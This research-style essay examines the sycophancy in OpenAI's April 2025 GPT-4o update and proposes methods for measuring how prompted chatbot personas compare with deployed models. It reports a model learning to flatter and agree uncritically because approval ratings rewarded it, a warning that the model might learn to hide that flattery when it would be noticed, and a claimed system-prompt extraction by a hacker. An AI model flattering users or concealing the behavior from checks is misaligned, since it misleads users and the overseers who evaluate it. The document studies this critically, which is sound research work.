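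For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, flattery scores 0.4 points worse overall (−0.8 + 0.4). If the main reward's share falls to 60%, flattery scores 0.2 points better (−0.6 + 0.8), so training now favors it even though neither reward's scores have changed.

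In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that the model had learned too much from exchanges users liked. These are credible accounts from people who could inspect the training, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the flattery that signal caused.

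Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with tests of personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which compared versions across different groups of users by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement on a test that measures approval.

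OpenAI compared several candidate versions in the A/B tests. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released it. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people were, if anything, slightly less keen to reuse a bot when a prompt made it more sycophantic. This may be because training on approval selects for the kinds of flattery people enjoy, while a prompt produces whatever the model associates with the instruction. But HH also differed from the other versions in ways unrelated to flattery, so its success can't be credited to flattery alone.

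### Obvious to some people and pleasing to others

OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with each new model, a step it called a "vibe check". OpenAI says some of them found the model's behavior slightly off and worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Perhaps the team's concerns never became a formal finding. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to its testers' impressions.

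OpenAI expected people to find the update fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently, but users began complaining almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

A version that wins A/B tests can still provoke a public backlash. A person rating one reply may enjoy the praise, while regular users have more chances to notice a pattern. When 500 million people use a product every week, even a small minority can produce many complaints, so the backlash doesn't show that most users noticed the flattery or disliked it.

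Later forum posts were similarly divided. Of the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues analyzed, about 9.5% expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, and about 10% were positive about it or related behavior. Only 1.3% described a loss of trust. A trained disposition can therefore be both noticeable and appealing, and a persona that matches it only in how many people notice it might still be far less likeable.

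OpenAI said after the episode that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and developers now publish such scores. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an automated audit by Anthropic that rates sycophancy from 1 to 10, with averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5. Averages like these would have helped detect the problem with the April update, which flattered people widely, but they could miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A model that scored 1.6 with 98% of users and 9 with the other 2% would average 1.75, close to Opus 5's 1.77.

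### What a system prompt could undo

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. For roughly a day, many people used a model that had a sycophantic disposition and a system prompt instruction meant to suppress it.

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes two system prompts that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The prompt used with the sycophantic version contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The later prompt contained instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the prompts are genuine, the first one encouraged some of the April flattery, so the flattery wasn't purely a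 trained disposition. The comparison doesn't show whether the instruction about the user's vibe was new in April or had also been used with less sycophantic versions.

OpenAI says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but the company replaced the model anyway and published no measurements of the prompt's effect. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of training, a researcher would need to test both the old and new models with both prompts. If the new model flattered far more than the old one under both prompts, most of the problem would come from its training.

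Shapira and colleagues' theory suggests why one instruction is an imprecise remedy. They derive the smallest change to the reward that would prevent training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each agreeing reply. The penalty is β × log(m_agree / m_correct) where training favors agreement and zero where it doesn't. For the poem, it is log(7.39 / 1.64), or 1.50. This returns affirming replies from 53% to their original 20%, while keeping what the model learned about choosing between a balanced reply and a challenge.

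The right penalty differs from message to message, whereas a system prompt gives the same instruction every time. A capable model may apply that instruction with some judgment but may also overcorrect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested anti-sycophancy prompts and found a trade-off between reducing deference and keeping the model willing to change its answer when it has good reason to.

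Sharma and colleagues had tried a related remedy on the reward model itself, adding a user's request for truthful replies before each conversation it scored. Replies selected with the prompted reward model were more truthful than those selected with the ordinary one, but much less truthful than those selected with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Much of the learned preference for sycophancy therefore remained despite the prompt.

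A prompt could also hide the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Goldman's article that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The booking assistant shifted in a similar way when it stopped lying and started discouraging bookings, although the cause was filtered training data, not a prompt. An instruction against flattery might remove the compliments but leave the uncritical agreement, which users find harder to notice.

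### The update as a natural experiment

The update suddenly changed an assistant that hundreds of millions of people used, so it resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the treatment people receive. It would be difficult to use as one because the most sycophantic version lasted only a few days, the system prompt changed partway through, and the update altered more than sycophancy.

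The periods before and after the April update don't provide a neutral comparison either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Comparing the April version with GG would therefore estimate only the effect of the April version's additional sycophancy.

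Researchers have learned more from the switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied Reddit discussions of AI companionship using an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. When GPT-5 arrived, the share of posts about changes to the model jumped (d = 0.85) and the share about creativity and sharing fell (d = −0.69). The paper calls the jump "not causal" but suggests that the release probably caused the other changes.

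The release convincingly explains the jump, since people had a new model to discuss. The fall in creative posts is harder to interpret because the figures are shares of all posts. If complaints rise from 10% to 30% of a forum's posts, everything else must fall from 90% to 70%, even if people post just as many pictures and poems as before.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit users' perceptions before and after several releases. For GPT-5, the changes visible within about nine days correlated at 0.78 with the results for the full period, so they didn't depend on a long follow-up. A short window makes it less likely that an unrelated event explains a change, but publicity around the release still could. Both studies measure what people chose to post, which may differ from how the model affected their decisions or relationships.

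Comparing people who use different models has another weakness. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after users complained that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's manner. From then on, people who used GPT-4o had often chosen it because they were attached to it. If they turned out lonelier than GPT-5 users, we couldn't tell from the comparison alone whether GPT-4o had made them lonely or lonely people had preferred it.

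A comparison group can remove some of these problems. Suppose the share of people who tell their chatbot that they have quit a job rises from 1.0% to 1.3% among ChatGPT users during an update, and from 1.0% to 1.1% among users of another assistant. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the update. Random assignment would make that assumption unnecessary.

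To measure only how a model's behavior changed, researchers can send the same messages to both versions instead of randomly assigning people to them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two Llama models this way. The models share a base model but had different post-training. Sycophantic agreement was about a tenth as common in the newer one, although the share of internal components involved in both sycophancy and lying had barely changed. Outsiders can't repeat this test on the withdrawn version of GPT-4o because OpenAI never released its weights.

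OpenAI's A/B tests are probably the best evidence of how the April 2025 version affected people, because such tests normally assign users to versions at random. They compared trained models in ordinary use, without a persona prompt written for an experiment. But OpenAI has reported only that people liked the new version and, through its employees, that they came back more often. OpenAI might also be able to tell from its records whether those people became more certain of bad ideas or acted on them, though the tests were not designed to measure this.

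## From a prompted bot to a deployed model: a worked calculation and a direct test

OpenAI could randomly assign its users to different trained models, but outside researchers usually have only a result from a prompted bot and a concern about a deployed model. They can estimate the deployed model's effect if they know how strong the trait is in both and how the effect changes with the trait's strength. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions provides these figures, along with a result for an ordinary chatbot to check the estimate against.

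### Estimating the default model's effect

If the researchers had tested only the more sycophantic bot and the no-chat condition, they would have found that a chat changed the gap between people with opposite leanings by only −0.033 standard deviations. Of the considerations this bot raised, 77.3% supported the user's leaning, compared with 61.9% for the baseline bot.

To carry the result over, they would also need to know how the gap changes with the supporting share. Conlon and Schwardmann plotted one against the other for each of the 30 tasks and both bots. The best-fitting line through the 60 points rises by 0.011 standard deviations per percentage point. The estimate for the baseline is then

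baseline's effect = prompted bot's effect + slope × (baseline's share − prompted bot's share)

= −0.033 + 0.011 × (61.9 − 77.3) = −0.20

The measured effect was −0.216. The 15.4-point difference in supporting share predicts a difference of 0.17 between the bots' effects, and the observed difference was 0.183. A researcher who assumed that the two bots had the same effect would have missed about 85% of the convergence.

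The same line gives the supporting share at which convergence would vanish:

61.9 + 0.216 / 0.011 = 81.5%

That is more than four supporting considerations for every opposing one. Starting from the prompted bot's result instead gives 80.3%.

These estimates are much less certain than they look. The slope has a standard error of 0.003, so plausible values run from about 0.005 to 0.017. The predicted difference between the bots could therefore be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.26. The vanishing point could be as low as 75% or above 100%, in which case some convergence would remain even with a completely one-sided chatbot.

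This calculation illustrates how to carry a result over, but the close agreement between 0.17 and 0.183 doesn't show that the method works, because half of the 60 points come from the baseline's own results. Validating it would require fitting the line to some tasks or models and predicting the results for others. The slope is also partly correlational, because the points differ in task as well as in bot, and what a chatbot says depends on the participant. Someone determined to keep their money may draw more supporting remarks from the bot, but would have kept the money anyway.

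A researcher who applies the method to another model has to measure its supporting share in the same way. When Conlon and Schwardmann used only the chatbots' first replies, the slope was 0.007. They have only first replies from the 102 deployed models, so 0.011 is the wrong slope for those models. For a model whose first replies scored 10 points below the baseline's, using 0.011 would overstate the extra convergence by 0.04.

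### Where a straight line fails

The calculation assumes that each extra point of sycophancy has the same effect. Kirk and colleagues found otherwise for relationship-seeking, where engagement and attachment peaked at a middle strength. Sycophancy might also have a curved effect. Suppose people pay less attention to a chatbot that often argues against them, so that convergence is greatest at the baseline's share and weaker on either side. One invented curve with this shape is

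change in gap = −0.216 + 0.183 × [(share − 61.9) / 15.4]²

Both this curve and a straight line can pass exactly through the two bots' results.

| Supporting share (%) | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 54.2 | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| 61.9 (baseline) | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 69.6 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 77.3 (prompted) | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 85.0 | +0.06 | +0.20 |

At 54.2%, the line predicts nearly twice as much convergence as the curve. Errors in this region would matter because about three quarters of the 102 deployed models were less sycophantic than the baseline. Some of the 60 points have lower supporting shares, but they come from particular tasks that may differ in other ways. Testing a third and fourth strength on the same tasks would show whether the relationship bends.

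A single score can also leave out differences that matter, such as how many facts a model states. The sentence that made the bot more sycophantic led it to support the user more, state fewer checkable facts, and give the right answer less often. In the baseline chats, each additional fact was associated with a 0.065 narrower gap, holding the number of supporting considerations constant. If facts cause that narrowing, a trained model with the prompted bot's supporting share but two more facts per conversation would bring people closer by a further 0.13, about the same effect as a 12-point drop in supporting share.

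Comparing the two underlying models provides a further check on the line. The added sentence changed the gap by 0.053 with GPT-4o and by 0.315 with GPT-5.2. If the supporting share explains this difference, the sentence should have raised the share by about 5 points with GPT-4o and about 29 points with GPT-5.2. If it raised both shares by about 15 points, the line doesn't account for whatever made the two effects so different.

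Even with a complete score, the estimate would be too large if users already discount an assistant's usual flattery.

Two instructions written for the experiment seem to matter less. The system prompt told both bots that they were talking to participants in a research study and asked them to keep their replies short. Conlon and Schwardmann removed each instruction in turn and collected new first replies. The baseline's supporting share fell from 64.3% to 62.0% without the mention of a study and to 62.3% without the request for brevity. Neither change was significant, and at 0.007 per point, either would shift the predicted gap by less than 0.02.

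### Reweighting individual conversations

Researchers can avoid assuming a straight line by working with individual conversations. The method in *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the effect of one collection of texts from people's responses to another, by giving more weight to texts typical of the target collection. For a chatbot, the weight of each reply would be

weight = probability that the trained model gives the reply / probability that the prompted bot gives it

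with both probabilities calculated for the same conversation so far.

Suppose a prompted bot affirms 95% of users and gives 5% a balanced reply, while the trained model would affirm 60% and give 40% a balanced reply. To match the trained model's mix, each of the bot's affirming replies gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63, and each balanced one a weight of 0.40 / 0.05, or 8. If people's certainty averages 5.2 out of 7 after affirmation and 4.4 after a balanced reply, the average is 5.16 for the prompted bot and an estimated 0.6 × 5.2 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 4.88 for the trained model.

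The method suits chatbots in one respect: among people who have had the same conversation so far, chance decides who gets which reply.

However, reweighting works badly when the persona is extreme. In this example, only 20 of the 400 participants would have received a balanced reply, but they would account for 40% of the estimate. The estimate would be about as precise as one based on 112 people. If the prompted bot never challenged anyone, reweighting could not be used to estimate how people respond to a challenge. The weights also multiply from turn to turn, so a conversation with four balanced replies would count 8⁴, or 4,096, times. Reweighting is therefore best suited to single replies or to personas that already behave much like the trained model.

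### Five groups for a direct test

A direct test would have some people talk to the trained model and others to a persona matched to it. A complete test would randomly assign people to five groups. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lacked two of these, the matched persona and the neutral bot.

| Group | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Default model that has the disposition | The effect researchers want to know |
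| Persona matched to the default's measured strength | Whether a prompt can reproduce that effect |
| Persona as strong as those in most experiments | How far the usual method misstates the effect |
| Neutral bot | The effect of a conversation without the trait |
| No chat | The effect of deciding alone |

The matched persona can't run on the default model, because that model already has the disposition and would match best with no prompt at all. Researchers need a counterpart that lacks the disposition. Ideally, they would use two versions of an open model that differ only in the training that produced the disposition, like the original and warmth-trained models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher compared. Both personas and the neutral bot would run on the original version. If the default model is a closed commercial product, the counterpart has to be an earlier version or another company's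 model, so a difference in effect could come from knowledge or fluency rather than prompting.

Comparing the strong persona with the neutral bot also guards against a misleading match. If no chatbot could change the outcome, the default model and the matched persona would match only because neither had any effect. A clear difference between the strong persona and the neutral bot would show that the outcome responds to the trait.

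### Matching the persona

To match the persona, researchers would record a pilot group talking to the default model. They would cut each transcript off before one of the model's replies, have the counterpart write its own reply under a draft prompt, and score both replies. They would revise the prompt until the scores agreed, then check the final wording on transcripts they had not used for tuning. They should also test both models on conversations that began with the persona, since the persona will face those conversations in the experiment.

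The two bots' scores for agreement, flattery and factual content should each match, both on average and for each topic and turn. Blind raters should also notice the trait about equally often in both bots.

The slope from the economic decisions gives a rough idea of how close the match must be. A 9-point difference in supporting share would shift the outcome by about 0.1 standard deviations, and a 3-point difference would shift it by about 0.03.

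Random rating errors can make two bots look more alike than they are. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that their raters' agreement rates would arise if Claude identified considerations correctly 93% of the time and the research assistants 84%. On a yes-or-no judgment, a rater who is right 84% of the time shrinks a true 10-point difference between bots to 6.8 points, because the errors multiply the difference by 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Flattery is especially hard to score consistently. Two research assistants' ratings of the same conversation correlated at only 0.22, so researchers would need to average over many conversations and raters.

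### How many participants

Comparing the default model with the matched persona calls for an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a version that sets the bounds at the smallest difference that would matter and runs two one-sided tests, one against each bound. Both tests must be significant to support equivalence.

For bounds of ±0.1 standard deviations, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, the number of people per group is

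n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,713

The value 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value 1.282 comes from the 20% risk of failure, which the formula splits into 10% at each bound because chance could push the estimate too far in either direction. The factor of 2 accounts for the error in both groups' averages.

The required number rises quickly if the match is imperfect or the bounds are narrower. The figures below assume one measurement per person and 80% power.

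| Bounds (standard deviations) | True difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0 | 70 |
| ±0.1 | 0 | 1,713 |
| ±0.1 | 0.033 | about 2,760 |
| ±0.1 | 0.05 | about 4,950 |
| ±0.046 | 0 | about 8,200 |

As the first row shows, Batista and Griffiths could run an equivalence test with only about 100 people per group because their bounds were half a standard deviation. Bounds a fifth as wide require about 25 times as many people.

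Even ±0.1 may be too wide. If a persona has an effect of 0.18, a trained model with half that effect, 0.09, would still fall within the bounds. The last row gives the number needed to show that two effects agree to within a quarter of 0.183. When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a bound, Lakens recommends using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. This is a reasonable fallback, but it makes the definition of "equivalent" depend on how large a sample the researchers can afford.

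Researchers who worry only that the persona overstates the trained model's effect need just one of the two tests. With a bound of 0.1, that test requires about 1,240 people per group.

Repeated measurements can make the full test practical. For 80% power with bounds of ±0.1, the estimated difference needs a standard error of about 0.034. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about 5,000 decisions per condition from 1,510 people and estimated the baseline's effect on the gap with a standard error of 0.035. At that rate, all five conditions would require roughly 2,600 people making ten decisions each. Participants who meet several bots might compare them, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the effects depended on the order of the tasks. This approach wouldn't suit an outcome such as attachment, which develops over weeks with a single bot.

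### Several wordings and several models

A large sample can't compensate for testing only one prompt. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, warn that slight changes in phrasing can drastically alter a model's output. Suppose the effects of equally sensible wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.08. An experiment with one wording then has an extra error of 0.08, more than twice the standard error the equivalence test allows, and adding participants doesn't reduce it. With 16 wordings, this error falls to 0.08 / √16, or 0.02.

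Researchers could therefore write a set of prompts, match each to the default model and randomly assign participants among them. They should also repeat the test with other pairs of trained models and their counterparts. Few suitable pairs exist, so they should report each pair's result separately and limit their conclusions to the models they tested.

### Replaying conversations

If the default model and the matched persona had different effects, the cause could be the text of their replies or the way their conversations developed. For example, participants might write less to a bot that flatters clumsily, which would give it less to respond to. To separate these explanations, researchers could show saved conversations with both bots to new participants, who would read them without replying. If readers responded alike to both sets of transcripts but live users responded differently to the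 two bots, the difference would have to come from the interaction.

Reading about someone else's problem is different from discussing one's own, so researchers should compare readers only with other readers. They should also use many transcripts with a few readers each, because a thousand people reading the same 50 transcripts would still see only 50 examples of how the bots behave.

Another option keeps participants talking about their own problems. After the third turn of a live conversation, the software could choose at random which model writes the next reply. Both models would then respond to the same kinds of conversation, so a systematic difference in what users wrote next would come from that one reply.

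### What a paper should report

Few research groups will run the full test, so readers will often have to judge from a paper's reported details whether its results carry over from a prompted bot to a deployed model. Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, is a good starting point. They asked 68 experts to rate possible items and 80 to vote on a revised list, then kept the 14 items that more than two thirds supported. Researchers who follow it report the exact model version, its settings, any fine-tuning or memory, the prompts, and whether people checked the output. The explanations in *GUIDE-LLM*, the full version, also cover changes made to a prompt during the study. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), an experiment in which people practiced conversations with role-playing chatbots, includes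 a completed copy.

This information helps another laboratory rebuild the bot, but it doesn't show whether the bot resembles a deployed assistant. No item covers the strength of a trait relative to deployed models. Transcripts and comparisons with other models would help most, but neither received enough votes to be required, so both are optional. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) also recommends stating early what the study aims to draw conclusions about and providing evidence that the model did its task as deployed.

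For an experiment with a prompted persona, a paper should also give:

- the model, version, product and users that the conclusion concerns
- the persona's and the deployed model's scores on the same participant messages, by topic and turn, with margins of error
- the result for each comparison group, base model and prompt wording
- the share of people who noticed the trait or suspected an instruction, in both the persona group and the default group
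- the prompts that the researchers tried and rejected, and their reasons
- how often the persona broke character, with outcomes for everyone assigned to it
- transcripts without personal details

Saved transcripts are valuable partly because automated raters can become unavailable. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4 while Conlon and Schwardmann were still adding models to their comparison, so they had to rate the later models with Sonnet 4.5. With saved transcripts, other researchers can score old and new conversations with the same rater.

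The deployed model's score is probably the cheapest of these additions. Researchers can get it after the experiment by sending participants' messages to the deployed model and rating its replies, without recruiting anyone else.
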